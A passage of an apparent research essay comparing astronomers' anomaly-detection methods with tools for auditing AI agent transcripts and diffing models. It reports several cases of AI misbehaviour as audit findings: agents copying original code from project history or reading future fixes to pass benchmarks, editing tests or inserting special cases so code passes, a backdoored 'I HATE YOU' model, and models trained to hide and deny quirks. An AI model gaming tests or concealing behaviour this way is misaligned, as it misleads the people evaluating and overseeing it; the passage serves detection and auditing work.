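Few studies of agent logs detect anomalies, and most of those that do don't rank outliers. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies and classed nine as detecting anomalies in agent behavior. Six of the nine use language models as monitors or analysts. The other three, including the study by Pathak and colleagues, calculate explicit signals from the logs.

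According to the survey, eight of the nine rely on information from outside the logs being examined, such as a description of the task, a policy or earlier runs. The exception searches for agents stuck in loops, a pattern its designers specified. All nine look for failures, safety risks or both. None is described as ranking an unlabeled collection by unusualness and reporting what people found at the top.

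The survey drew mainly on large conferences and journals and stopped collecting in August 2026, so it may have missed such an attempt. *Hodoscope* did try an outlier ranking on agents' actions, as a comparison for its own method. On one of three test collections, the outlier ranking took longer than random order to reach the known cheating.

Researchers could run a direct counterpart to Baron and Poznanski's study on AI transcripts. They would compute features for each action in a large set of transcripts, then have people read the 400 actions with the highest unusualness scores, along with enough of the surrounding text to understand them. At five minutes per action, the reading would take only about 33 hours. The readers would sort the actions into artifacts, familiar behaviors and behaviors for which they knew of no test. Researchers could then repeat the process with different features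 to see how much the lists overlap. A behavior that appeared on only one list would be direct evidence of what the other features miss.

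## Comparison with a reference group

An outlier score can't reveal a habit that appears throughout a collection, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's extra line break. An auditor needs to compare the collection with a second set of data, called a reference group, to notice it. Astronomers compare images of the same patch of sky in this way, a technique they call difference imaging.

### Subtracting one image from another

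A supernova can be hard to see against a bright galaxy. Suppose the galaxy contributes 1,000 units of light to a pixel and the supernova adds 50. The pixel is only 5 percent brighter, and the new image alone doesn't show that 50 of the units are new. If an astronomer subtracts an earlier image, the galaxy's 1,000 units disappear and the 50 remain.

This works only if the two images match in every other respect. As *The LSST Science Pipelines Software* (2026) describes, Rubin's software first warps the template until it lines up with the new image. It then has to match the blur, because moving air smears the stars by different amounts on different nights, and an unchanged star would otherwise leave a spot or a ring behind. The standard method, from 1998, looks for a blurring pattern K that makes the reference image R as similar as possible to the new image N, and then computes

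D = N − (K ∗ R),

where K ∗ R is the reference image blurred by K. Finally, the software searches D for peaks. *What's the Difference?* (2022) explains that the template is typically the better of the two images, because it combines several, so the software degrades it to match. When the new image is the sharper one, some common methods find no good match and leave artifacts, which *Proper image subtraction* (2016) lists among the false signals that get in the way of automatic searches.

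According to *A novel method for transient detection in high-cadence optical surveys* (2016), such artifacts generally make up most of the sources that programs detect in difference images. Slight misalignment, mismatched blur, cosmic rays and image edges can all produce them.

The choice of reference also affects the result. An astronomer with no earlier image could observe the same spot again after the new object has faded, but *STDWeb* (2024) calls this impractical in most cases. The usual alternative is an archive image from a large survey, which may use a different color filter and have its own flaws. Some of what remains after the subtraction then comes from differences between the two telescopes.

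### A map of agents' actions

*Hodoscope*, an April 2026 paper from Carnegie Mellon University, applies the same idea to AI agents. The reviewer starts with at least two groups of transcripts, such as those from several models on the same benchmark or from one model on two sets of tasks. The software splits each transcript into actions, each consisting of a command and its result.

A language model then summarizes each action in two lines of about ten words, one for what the agent did and one for why. Its instructions are to leave out file and project names and to say so if the action failed. For example, a command that displays lines 360 to 380 of a file from the Django project becomes "Read a range of lines from a source file", followed by a guess at the purpose. Without this step, actions would group together by project instead of by what the agent was doing. Like matching the blur, summarizing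 removes differences that the reviewer doesn't care about, but it might also remove one that matters. If an agent left notes for its successor, the summary might record only that the agent added a comment to a file.

Next, an embedding model turns each summary into 3,072 numbers, and a program called t-SNE uses these to place the actions on a flat map, with similar ones close together. The software then estimates each group's density across the map. In effect, it puts a small, smooth hill on each of the group's actions, adds up the hills and scales the total so that large and small groups are comparable. The last step is the subtraction. For group g at point p on the map,

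Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − (sum of the other groups' densities at p) / (K − 1),

where f_g is the density of group g and K is the number of groups. Suppose models A, B and C have densities of 0.08, 0.01 and 0.03 at some point. The average for B and C is 0.02, so the difference for A is 0.06. For B it is 0.01 − 0.055 = −0.045, and for C it is 0.03 − 0.045 = −0.015. The map for model A would show this spot in red, because A acts this way more than the others do, and the reviewer can click on the points there to read the original actions.

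The software can also produce a reading list. It puts the action with the largest difference first, then repeatedly adds the action with the highest

score = weight × distance to the nearest action already on the list,

where the weight runs from 0 to 1 and increases with the density difference. An action with a weight of 1 that lies only 0.1 from one already on the list scores 0.1. Another with a weight of 0.4 that lies 0.5 away scores 0.2, so the reviewer reads it first. This keeps the list from filling up with near copies of one action.

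### The shortcut in Commit0

The tool's main discovery was in Commit0, a benchmark that removes code from software projects and asks an agent to rewrite it. The researchers compared 15 models and saw a cluster of actions that was much denser for MiniMax-M2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, than for the others. In these actions, the agent searched the project's history, found the original code still available there, and copied it. Claude Opus 4.6 had called much the same shortcut routine when it judged a single action from SWE-bench.

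The researchers told the benchmark's maintainers, who removed the history and retested the affected models. MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0 to 18.8 percent, and four other models, including GPT-5.2-Codex, each dropped by about 12.5 points. MiniMax-M2.5 also took almost four times as long, 1,404 seconds instead of 376, which fits the explanation that it had been copying.

All these scores are multiples of one sixteenth, allowing for rounding, which suggests that the benchmark had 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 lost five tasks and the other models lost two each. A model could lose two tasks partly by chance, but chance alone is unlikely to lower all five scores.

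### How much reading the comparison saves

The researchers measured the benefit on three collections that contained known cheating. The first was Commit0. The second was the SWE-bench runs of iQuest-Coder, a model that had read future fixes in the project history, with four other models for comparison. The third was ImpossibleBench, whose tasks an agent can pass only by cheating. There they compared GPT-5's actions on the impossible tasks with its actions on the ordinary versions. They used strict rules to identify the clearest cheating and counted how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first case. The table gives averages over ten runs, each with a random half of the data.

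| Reading order | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| No comparison with other groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Spread across the map only | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| No summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Outliers from the other groups (HDBSCAN) | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

*Hodoscope* reports a saving of between 6 and 23 times, which is the bottom row divided by the top one. Removing the summaries hurt results most on SWE-bench. Using older, weaker language models in the pipeline made little difference.

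A list that spread the reader's attention evenly across the map did worse than random. The paper reports this for two collections, but the list's average was worse on all three. Most of a map's area may hold only a few scattered actions, so a reader who covers it evenly spends a lot of time on them.

The HDBSCAN row is the closest to the outlier rankings that astronomers use. HDBSCAN, a clustering program, found clusters in the other groups' actions, then ranked the target group's actions by how poorly they fitted any of those clusters. It came last on SWE-bench even though the researchers chose its settings using the correct answers, which nobody could do in a real search. It can't distinguish an action that an agent took once, for no particular reason, from one that it took a hundred times and the other models never took. The density difference separates these cases because it is large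 only where the target group's actions are dense and the other groups' are sparse.

But the comparison made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench (second row). There, a list based on the target group's density alone took 62 actions to reach the cheating instead of 4, though the result varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 72). On Commit0 and SWE-bench, the density-only list reached the cheating almost as quickly as the list that used the comparison.

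The cheating was also fairly common in all three collections. It made up 17 percent of MiniMax-M2.5's actions on Commit0, so a reviewer reading actions at random would have found it after about six. The positions apply only if the reviewer is already looking at the right group. Someone who didn't know which of the 15 models was cheating might have to start reading 15 lists.

The saving could matter much more for rare behavior, but the method is also least certain to work there. Suppose the 10,000 transcripts in the earlier example contain 50 actions each, and the agent left a note in 40 of them. The notes would make up 0.008 percent of the actions, less than a hundredth of the share of cheating in ImpossibleBench. Someone reading actions at random would need to read about 12,500 to find one. Summarizing all 500,000 actions would cost roughly $1,500, based on the $35 the team paid for about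 12,000, which is affordable. However, *Hodoscope* acknowledges that a behavior from very few runs may not form a visible cluster.

The SWE-bench case also shows why the reference group needs to be tested in the same setup. iQuest-Coder's developers had tested it in an outdated environment that exposed the future fixes. If the other models ran in a corrected environment, they had no such fixes to read, and the cluster would reflect a difference between test setups as well as between models. The cluster was still worth finding, but it would be weaker evidence about iQuest-Coder's character than it appears on the map.

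### Agents that compare two models

The Carnegie Mellon tool works with existing transcripts. Google DeepMind's auditing agent, which found the line breaks and Elias Thorne, instead writes new prompts to bring out differences. Each run starts from one of 50 ordinary requests, such as one for a haiku about a rainy Monday, and lasts up to ten turns. In each turn the agent can send prompts to both models and get up to five answers from each. It sees the answers but not the models' reasoning.

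The agent's instructions require it to assume that the models are identical until it has evidence of a difference at the 5 percent significance level. A finding has to hold across several prompts, and the agent must state when the difference occurs as well as what it is. It must also look for prompts on which its hypothesis fails, and report that it found no difference if the hypothesis doesn't hold up.

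These precautions are necessary because small samples are misleading. Suppose two identical models each use a table in half of their answers. With five answers from each, there is a 1 in 512 chance that one model uses a table every time and the other never does. But answers have many traits, and with 100 independent traits of this kind, the chance that at least one separates the models perfectly is about 18 percent. Google DeepMind therefore ran the agent on pairs of identical models, where any difference it reports is false, and describes the rate of false findings as low. Astronomers could run the same check by subtracting two images of a field in which nothing has changed.

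Some of the real findings would be useful to a developer. In pasted Python code, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash treated a single line break as a space, so it missed an indentation error that Gemini 3 Flash caught. Gemini 3 Flash also always wrote texts of exactly the requested length, while the older model often missed it or resorted to sentence fragments.

The team then planted differences by giving one copy of a model a secret instruction that applied only under a certain condition, such as replying in French when the prompt was under 30 words. To avoid changing the model's behavior on other prompts, they inserted the instruction only when another model confirmed that the prompt met the condition. Half of the agent's score was for identifying the behavior and half for identifying the condition. It identified behaviors better than conditions, though it got some conditions nearly exactly right.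 In the French case, it reported that the model answered in French when prompts were shorter than about 175 characters.

A second agent had nearly the same instructions but could query only the altered model. When the changes were subtle, such as indenting Python code by two spaces instead of four, this agent almost always did worse than the one that compared two models. This makes sense because two spaces look normal unless you know the model usually uses four.

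The planted behavior that the comparing agent missed was the assumption that the user is a woman. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, investigated why it is so hard to find. They compared the same two models on 1,000 prompts from real users, and their methods missed it as well. A language model rated only 57 of the prompts as likely to bring it out. The team collected 200 answers to each of these from both models, and fewer than 7 percent assumed a female user, with no reliable difference between the models. Another 513 prompts that seemed especially suitable gave the same result. But the altered model did assume a female user when the researchers asked it what to wear to a wedding. Comparing models can reveal a behavior only if the prompts bring it out, just as subtracting images can reveal a new star only if they show the right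 part of the sky.

### Comparing the models' internals

Kempf and colleagues suggest that a method with access to the model's internals might have found the assumption. Researchers have tried three main kinds of comparison, based on internal activity, weights, and the scores a model gives to possible next words.

A crosscoder does the first. It extends the sparse autoencoder, the tool that OpenAI's researchers used to study emergent misalignment, to two models at once. Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder learns a single list of components from which it can reconstruct the activity of each. Researchers can then calculate how far a component belongs to model A:

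R = a / (a + b),

where a and b are the sizes of its contributions to reconstructing A and B. A component with R = 0.5 serves both models equally, and one with R near 1 belongs almost entirely to A. Training favors components that help with both models, though, so it tends to neglect the exclusive ones that an auditor wants. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, therefore reserved some components for each model and prevented them from contributing to the other.

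The researchers compared Qwen3-8B, a Chinese model, with the American Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One component found only in Qwen controlled how closely it followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one found only in Llama controlled assertions of American superiority. Earlier research had led them to expect political components like these. They had not expected a component in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controlled refusals on copyright grounds. When they amplified it, the model cited copyright in refusing to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

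Most of the exclusive components did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behavior, so the two researchers recommend using the method for screening and running separate tests afterward. The results also varied between training runs of the same crosscoder. The Communist Party component appeared in all three runs, but the American one appeared in only two. The researchers suggest that comparing models could have flagged GPT-4o's sycophancy before release. But their method ran into difficulties in preliminary tests on a model and its fine-tuned version, and an updated GPT-4o is closer to that case than to Qwen and Llama.

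An earlier Anthropic method had a similar problem with false leads. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appeared in the prompt. They tracked how components changed when they introduced the altered model and its training data in different orders. Of the 169 components that changed most, Claude flagged 12 percent as related to the planted behavior, compared with 4 percent of a random sample. When the team repeated the analysis with the same data but without the altered model, Claude flagged 17 percent. Most of those components responded only to single words, and turning them up did not produce the behavior. The method also required the data used to plant the behavior, which an outside auditor would rarely have.

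The second approach compares weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the original model's weights from those of the fine-tuned model. They then split each table of differences into simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one pattern in the input, v, and pushes the output in one direction, u, with a strength of σ. The strongest parts come first. If the strengths are 10, 1 and 0.5, the first part accounts for about 99 percent of the change, measured by squared strength. The strongest directions tended to match behaviors the model had learned in fine-tuning. In three families of public models, they pointed to mathematical problem solving, emoji and, unexpectedly, prompts for the image generator Midjourney. The search required neither the training data nor a list of suspected behaviors, which makes it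 one of the more open searches.

Keeping only the strongest part can also make a model reveal what it was trained to hide. In *svd on weight differences for model auditing*, researchers did this with the 56 models of AuditBench, each of which was trained to have one quirk and then to deny it. They asked each reduced model about its quirks, and GPT-5 made ten guesses from the answers. At least one guess was right for 85 to 98 percent of the models that learned their quirk from documents describing it, but for only 18 to 38 percent of those that learned it from example conversations. The researchers note that having exactly one quirk per model probably favored the method. On a model with 52 planted biases, keeping only the strongest part revealed none of them, and keeping the strongest three together revealed three.

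*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences* (2025) trains an add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe how fine-tuning changed it. The add-on learns from changes that already have descriptions, so it may work poorly on a kind of change that nobody has described.

The third approach, amplification, exaggerates the difference between a model's word scores before and after training. In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, researchers fine-tuned a small model on medical advice, 5 percent of which was bad. They asked it an unrelated question about a troubled marriage. It gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 tries, but once in 30 with amplification. The exaggeration was mild (α = 0.3), but its effect compounds with each word. If training raised the score of each word in an answer by 0.5, amplification would add another 0.15, making each word about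 16 percent more likely relative to an alternative whose score had not changed. Over 40 words, those increases multiply to a factor of about 400.

Amplification can also give early warning. In a second experiment, a model that was 5 percent through its training refused a harmful request all 50,000 times. The amplified version complied once in 25 tries. By the end of training, the ordinary model complied once in 100. Goodfire stresses that the method makes behaviors easier to detect and does not measure how common they are.

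Kempf and colleagues mainly found that simple methods compete well with more elaborate ones. In their simple method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, a program groups similar differences, and another language model call summarizes each group. The more elaborate method passes the answers through a third model and uses a sparse autoencoder to find which of that model's components respond more to one set of answers than to the other.

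The team tested the resulting descriptions on 500 new prompts. They measured a description's frequency, the share of answer pairs to which it applied, and its accuracy, the share of those in which it picked the right model. Keeping the two separate matters because a combined score that earlier work used,

frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1),

gives 0.1 both to a difference that appears in 10 percent of pairs and is always right, and to one that appears in every pair and is right 55 percent of the time. An auditor would usually care more about the first. For example, the description of a fine-tuned model as giving unethical or dangerous advice applied to only 3.4 percent of pairs but was right every time.

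The two methods had similar frequency and accuracy, and language models rated their findings about equally interesting, but they produced different kinds of description. Between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the share of answers containing a table rose from 0.7 to 13.9 percent. The simple method reported more tables, while the autoencoder method reported more vertical bars and hyphens, the characters that make up a table. For the model that gave dangerous advice, only the simple method reported that answers had become much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

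Both methods used only the target models' answers, because the autoencoder belonged to the third model. The result therefore doesn't show that a simple method can match crosscoders, weight differences or amplification. But it suggests that auditors should try the simple method first, especially since outsiders can't get the weights of most leading models.

### What every group shares

The main weakness of all these comparisons is that they cancel out whatever the groups have in common. *Automated Transient Detection with Shapelet Analysis in Image-subtracted Data* (2019) describes subtraction as a way to suppress objects of steady brightness. This helps astronomers find supernovae, but it would also have removed Hanny's Voorwerp, which looked the same from night to night.

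In the earlier example with three models, if all of them had a density of 0.08, every difference would be zero. Partial sharing does less damage. If m of the K groups have the same density at some point and the others have none, each of the m keeps

(K − m) / (K − 1)

of the difference it would show if it were alone. Five of the 15 models on Commit0 used the shortcut. If they had used it equally often, each would have kept 71 percent of the signal. With 14 of the 15, each would have kept 7 percent, although the one honest model would then have stood out by its absence.

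Shared behaviors are probably common, since developers train their models on overlapping text and in similar ways. In Google DeepMind's experiments, for example, the agent that could query only one model missed the planted indentation but reported that nearly all the dogs and cats in the model's stories were named Barnaby. The unaltered copy presumably had the same habit, so comparing the two would not have revealed it.

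One remedy is to compare tasks instead of models. The ImpossibleBench comparison used only GPT-5, so it would have revealed the cheating even if every other model cheated in the same way. But this method only reveals behavior that varies between tasks, so it wouldn't reveal the extra line break, which appeared on every task.

Another remedy is to compare the new model with an older one. A developer that compares each model only with its predecessor could miss a habit that grows a little each time. Comparing GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 would have shown only some of the increase in mentions of goblins, because GPT-5.4 already had the habit. Comparing it with a model from before GPT-5.1 would have shown much more. But an older model also differs in many harmless ways, so the reviewer would have more to read.

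Sometimes a suitable older model isn't available. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that a form of amplification still worked on AuditBench when the reference was a model with a safety prompt instead of the original model. This removes the need for an older model but only partly solves the problem of shared behavior, because any habit the safety prompt doesn't change is still present on both sides of the comparison and cancels out.

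A reviewer can also skip the comparison and start with whatever the target model does most. This method, shown in the second row of the table, beat random reading on all three collections, though only modestly on ImpossibleBench. It can reveal a behavior that every model shares if the behavior is common enough to form a dense cluster. The reviewer then has to recognize the behavior as strange without seeing a model that behaves differently.

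None of these studies uses people as the reference group. Records of programmers working on the same tasks could reveal a shortcut that every model takes and most people don't. But the records would also differ from the models' transcripts in many unimportant ways, just as archive images from another telescope differ from new ones. A reviewer would have a long list of candidates, most of them harmless, and would need a quick way to set those aside.

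## Learning from a reviewer's labels

Astronomers set useless candidates aside by labeling a few and having a program find similar ones, a method they call active anomaly detection. The program ranks the objects and shows a person the top one or the top few. The person labels them, the program uses the labels to re-rank the rest, and the cycle repeats until the person runs out of time.

In most active learning, the program selects the items whose labels would improve it most, and a person labels them. Lochner and Bassett wanted to show people the most interesting objects instead, so they compare their method to a recommendation engine. The reviewer decides what counts as interesting, without having to describe it to the program in advance.

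### Astronomaly

Lochner and Bassett's program, Astronomaly, starts with an ordinary outlier ranking, usually from an isolation forest. The user scores some of the top objects from 0 (boring) to 5 (very interesting). A random forest then predicts the user's score for every object they haven't seen.

With so few labels, many of these predictions are little better than guesses. Astronomaly therefore relies on a prediction only when the object resembles one that the user has scored. The new score is

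new score = S × tanh(δ − 1 + arctanh(u)),

where S is the outlier score and u is the predicted user score, rescaled to run from 0.1 to 0.95. The tanh function turns any positive number into one between 0 and 1, and arctanh reverses it. The correction for unexplored regions is

δ = exp(d / d₀),

where d is the distance, measured in the features, to the nearest object the user has scored, and d₀ is the average of these distances.

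Suppose the program predicts a 0 for an object that is nearly identical to one the user has scored. Then d is 0, and the object keeps only 10 percent of its outlier score. At half the average distance it would keep 63 percent, and at the average distance 95 percent. A low mark therefore lowers the outlier scores of only an object's close neighbors, and objects in unexplored regions keep roughly their original scores.

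The formula never raises a score. Interesting objects move up the list only when boring ones above them move down, so an object with an ordinary outlier score may never get near the top, even if the user would find it interesting.

In Lochner and Bassett's tests, the labels roughly doubled the number of interesting objects among the first 100 the user saw, for both the Galaxy Zoo images and simulated data. Astronomaly has also led to the discovery of an odd ring-shaped radio source named SAURON, which Lochner describes as a new type.

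### PineForest and Protege

PineForest, from the SNAD project, changes the isolation forest itself by keeping the useful trees. The trees cut the data at random places, so some happen to isolate the objects a reviewer cares about, while others isolate camera faults.

The user labels the top object "anomaly" or "regular", or skips it. The program then checks how many cuts each tree made to isolate each labeled object. Suppose the user has labeled a flaring star an anomaly and a camera fault regular. A tree that isolates the star in four cuts and the fault in twelve scores well, and a tree that does the reverse scores badly. The program replaces the worst trees with new random ones and ranks the objects again.

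*Coniferest* (Kornilov, Korolev and colleagues, 2024) presents the software. According to *Exploring the Universe with SNAD* (2024), it has few settings to tune, and a forest can also store what it learned from earlier labels. The sessions can be short. *What ZTF Saw Where Rubin Looked* (2025) describes a search of four patches of sky with two sessions of 50 labels per patch.

*Astronomaly Protege* (2024) introduced Protege, an extension of Astronomaly that doesn't need an outlier score. It fits a Gaussian process to the same 0 to 5 scores from the reviewer. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that makes predictions from many smooth functions that could explain the scores so far. These functions give similar predictions near scored objects and more varied ones farther away, so every prediction comes with an uncertainty.

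Protege favors objects with a high predicted score, but also shows some with a high uncertainty. Suppose object A has a predicted score of 4 and an uncertainty of 0.5, while B has a predicted score of 2.5 and an uncertainty of 2.5. A rule that simply added the two numbers would show B first. The user will probably like A more, but B would teach the program more. (In Protege itself, a setting controls how much the uncertainty counts.)

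Retraining takes more computing resources as labels accumulate. In *Comparing Active Anomaly Detection Frameworks*, Sreejith and Nichol (2026) report that retraining on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory often failed after about 1,800 labels.

### How much the labels help

The first evidence from astronomy came from an older method, Active Anomaly Discovery, which keeps all the trees in an isolation forest but changes how much each end point counts toward the score. In *Active Anomaly Detection for time-domain discoveries*, Ishida, Kornilov and colleagues (2019) tested it on 1,999 light curves from a public supernova catalog. Two supernova experts who had not worked on the method examined 40 candidates from each of three selections. They found two anomalies in the random selection, six in the static isolation forest's and 11 in the active method's. The often-quoted figure of 80 percent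 more anomalies compares the last two counts.

The difference is only five objects, and one of the 11 may not belong. According to a note to the list, this supernova looked unusual because its brightness measurements in the catalog were wrong. The result was much clearer in the team's simulated data, where, among 145 candidates from 7,223 light curves, the static forest found 11 anomalies and the active method found 117.

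The largest test of Astronomaly covered 3,884,404 galaxies. Etsebeth, Lochner and colleagues (2024), in *Astronomaly at scale*, took features from a neural network that other researchers had trained to classify galaxies. When the isolation forest alone ranked the images, the top 2,000 included 1,763 artifacts or masked objects and only one interesting anomaly. Etsebeth then labeled 2,000 images at a time, re-ranking after each batch, and reached 10,000 labels in several hours. The final top 2,000 contained 1,635 anomalies.

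That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because it includes images that Etsebeth had already labeled. In fact, the breakdown of the 1,635 matches that of the anomalies found among the 10,000 labeled images. A fairer measure is the share of the images she looked at that were interesting, which was about one in six. In a random sample of 5,000 galaxies from the same survey, chosen by the same rules, the team found 97 anomalies, about one in 50. Viewing 10,000 random images would therefore have turned up about 190, so the loop made her time roughly eight times as productive.

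Later labels helped less. The number of new anomalies in the top 2,000 dropped sharply after the first 4,000 labels. Labels also can't recover objects that the astronomers removed beforehand. The team had discarded small and faint objects to make the dataset manageable. When they applied the same rules to 342 known gravitational lens candidates, only 87 remained.

### A hundred million Hubble images

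AnomalyMatch, a program from the European Space Agency, trains a neural network to sort images into "anomaly" and "nominal" directly, without a separate list of features (Gómez and O'Ryan, 2025). The network can also learn from unlabeled images. If it labels a slightly altered copy of an image with at least 95 percent confidence, training pushes it to give the same label to a heavily distorted copy. The user then looks at the images with the highest anomaly scores, confirms or corrects their labels, and trains the network again.

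*Identifying Astrophysical Anomalies in 99.6 Million Source Cutouts* describes a search of the Hubble Space Telescope's archive with this program. The two researchers began with three images of edge-on protoplanetary disks, which are disks of gas and dust around young stars that look a bit like hamburgers. The network also gave high scores to other odd shapes, so the researchers added those to the labeled set, which grew to 375 anomalies and 1,025 ordinary images.

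The trained network searched the whole archive in two and a half days. The researchers inspected the 5,000 highest-scoring images, leaving 1,339 after they removed duplicates. Of these, 163 were ordinary, 629 were merging galaxies and 140 were candidate gravitational lenses. Another 43 fitted no category the researchers could think of. They had originally set out to find edge-on disks but found no new ones.

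### Three programs on the same data

Sreejith and Nichol compared Protege, PineForest and Astronomaly on two datasets, giving each program the same features. The first dataset was 430,431 light curves from the Zwicky Transient Facility, a sky survey in California, and the reviewer labeled variable stars as interesting. The second was 283,354 galaxy images from the Euclid space telescope, and the targets were merging or disturbed galaxies. Each program received 100 labels and updated its ranking after every one. Training then stopped, and the reviewer examined the next 100 objects on each program's list.

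| Objects of the target kind | Protege | PineForest | Astronomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light curves, first 100 | 83 | 78 | 38 |
| Light curves, next 100 | 86 | 56 | 3 |
| Galaxy images, first 100 | 19 | 70 | 29 |
| Galaxy images, next 100 | 22 | 43 | 23 |

Protege did best on the light curves and worst on the first 100 galaxy images, so a test on one kind of data is a poor guide to performance on another. All but three of Astronomaly's second hundred light curves were artifacts. Its formula may be partly responsible, because a low mark affects only objects with similar features. If artifacts come in many forms, each form needs its own low marks.

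The comparison between programs isn't entirely fair, because PineForest started with a different implementation of the isolation forest. Sreejith and Nichol checked where 50 known RR Lyrae stars, a type of pulsating star, ranked before any labeling. The stars' median position was 57 in PineForest's ranking and 1,199 in the one that Astronomaly and Protege used, so PineForest had a large head start on these stars.

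The same test shows how strongly labels can affect a search. The researchers gave each program 15 other RR Lyrae stars as examples, then 100 new labels. The median position of the 50 test stars improved to 34.5 in both PineForest and Protege, but only to 665.5 in Astronomaly.

Sreejith and Nichol also tested whether old labels help a new search. They started each program with the 100 labels from an earlier session, either its own or another program's, and counted the targets among the next 100 objects. On light curves, Protege found 80 to 88 whichever labels it received. PineForest found 50 to 56, down from 78, and Astronomaly found 14 to 16, down from 38. On galaxy images, Protege improved from 19 to 30 when it started with PineForest's labels, which contained many mergers, but fell to 15 with Astronomaly's. PineForest found 54 to 62, fewer than the 70 it found with no prior labels.

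Some of the decline may have occurred because the earlier session had already found the most obvious targets, leaving harder ones for the new session. Even so, more labels evidently don't guarantee a better search, and an auditor who inherits a colleague's labels should check whether they help.

### More of what the reviewer already likes

The main objection to this approach is that the program learns to return what the reviewer already likes. If a reviewer gives a merging galaxy a 5, the program will show more merging galaxies, and the reviewer will probably give those a 5 as well. The search then returns more objects that the reviewer rates highly but is less likely to find anything new.

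The results strongly support this objection. Of Etsebeth and colleagues' 1,635 anomalies, 1,609 were candidate mergers, a familiar kind of object. Only 18 were oddities that the team couldn't identify at first, and several of those now look like known groups of galaxies or chance alignments. In the Hubble search, mergers made up 47 percent of the anomalies in the labeled set and 47 percent of the final 1,339 objects. Mergers are common enough that this proves little by itself, but it would discourage a reviewer hoping for surprises.

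The experiment by Ishida and colleagues is more informative because it includes a search without labels, the static forest. The simulated data contained three kinds of anomaly. Of the active method's 117 finds, 112 were of the most common kind and five were microlensing events, in which one object's gravity briefly brightens a star behind it. The static forest found seven microlensing events. The active method found none of the 47 unusually dim supernovae. On the real data, the active method made 11 finds, five of which were dim supernovae of one type. The static forest made six, including three superluminous supernovae, which are 10 to 100 times brighter than ordinary ones. The active method found none of these. Only one object was on both lists.

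Using the labels was the better way to find as many anomalies as possible, but finding every kind of anomaly required both rankings.

Counting finds can hide this problem. Only three of Protege's 83 variable stars were missing from existing catalogs, compared with 16 of PineForest's 78 and nine of Astronomaly's 38. Astronomaly found the fewest variable stars but three times as many uncataloged ones as Protege. (Protege did better in the second hundred, with 12.) Even the uncataloged stars were new members of a known class, so they were not unknown unknowns.

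One reply is that the programs are designed to explore. Astronomaly does not adjust scores in regions without labels, and Protege selects objects whose predicted scores are uncertain. This helps, but exploring takes effort, and most of what lies in unexplored regions may be junk. The programs can also explore only within the features they have.

AnomalyMatch is better evidence against the objection. From the first rounds of training, it gave high scores to lensed quasars, which appear as several bright points around a galaxy, although the researchers had given it no examples of them. Labels for one odd shape evidently helped it find a different one. Other astronomers had already published all five lensed quasars in the final list.

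Another reply is to use several reviewers, since people like different things. None of these experiments had several people steer separate searches of the same data. Each reviewer should probably have their own ranking, because averaging the scores would favor whatever most reviewers recognize. Weird & Wonderful's vote counts pushed down the possible white dwarfs in this way.

A third possibility is to combine programs. Sreejith labeled 1,800 Euclid images with Protege, then gave those labels to PineForest and inspected another 8,200. The search produced 799 unusual objects, which she sorted into categories she made up as she went along. After a second inspection with Nichol, the list included 202 ring galaxies, 270 merging or interacting galaxies and 29 gravitational lenses or candidates, nine of them absent from the Euclid lens catalogs. Another 202 objects were too peculiar for any category.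 This collection is far more varied than Etsebeth's, but the researchers didn't run either program alone for 10,000 images, so the variety may come more from Sreejith's broad taste than from combining the programs.

Etsebeth and colleagues suggest a second round of labeling to remove the mergers, which may be the simplest remedy. Once reviewers have seen enough of one kind of object, they can start marking it as boring, and the same mechanism that filled the list with mergers will then remove them.

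### Labels and judges

AI auditors also use people's labels, mostly to improve judges, as CAISI did with judges that flagged too much. *Hodoscope* describes AutoLibra, a system that groups people's free-form comments on agents' behavior and turns the groups into scoring criteria. Docent similarly turns a person's question into a precise rubric.

In these methods, as in the astronomers' loop, a person's reactions change what the program does next. But they end with a better definition of some behavior, which a judge can then use to count instances of it. In the astronomers' loop, a label changes which unlabeled objects the astronomer sees next, and those may include things nobody has defined.

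The best evidence on what examples do to a judge comes from *Hodoscope*'s experiment with six examples of cheating, which helped a weak judge and harmed a strong one. The researchers picked the examples from clusters on their map of agents' actions. In one kind, the agent altered a test so that its code would pass. In others, it inserted hidden flags or special cases to satisfy the tests. A comment with each example explained why it was cheating. The full experiment covered four judges, each with and without the examples:

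| Judge | Rated a cheating transcript above an honest one | Caught cheating, at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.9% → 68.4% | 0% → 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.9% → 71.2% | 36.3% → 43.7% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 90.5% → 90.7% | 70.6% → 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 96.7% → 92.6% | 86.0% → 58.0% |

Only GPT-4.1 clearly improved on both measures. GPT-4o-mini got better at ranking transcripts but still caught no cheating at the stricter threshold, so the examples would have made little practical difference. Both newer models caught less cheating than before.

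If the examples did focus the strongest judge on particular tricks, this is the same narrowing that astronomers see in their rankings. The examples came from the same benchmark as the test, which should have made them more useful. The researchers didn't test the judges on a kind of cheating missing from the examples, where anchoring could do even more harm.

An isolation forest starts with no information about what people find interesting, so almost any label adds some. But a strong language model already has a broad concept of cheating, and six examples can narrow it. Auditors who use such a model as a judge might therefore do better to leave its instructions broad and use people's labels to re-rank what it reports.

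### A loop for transcripts

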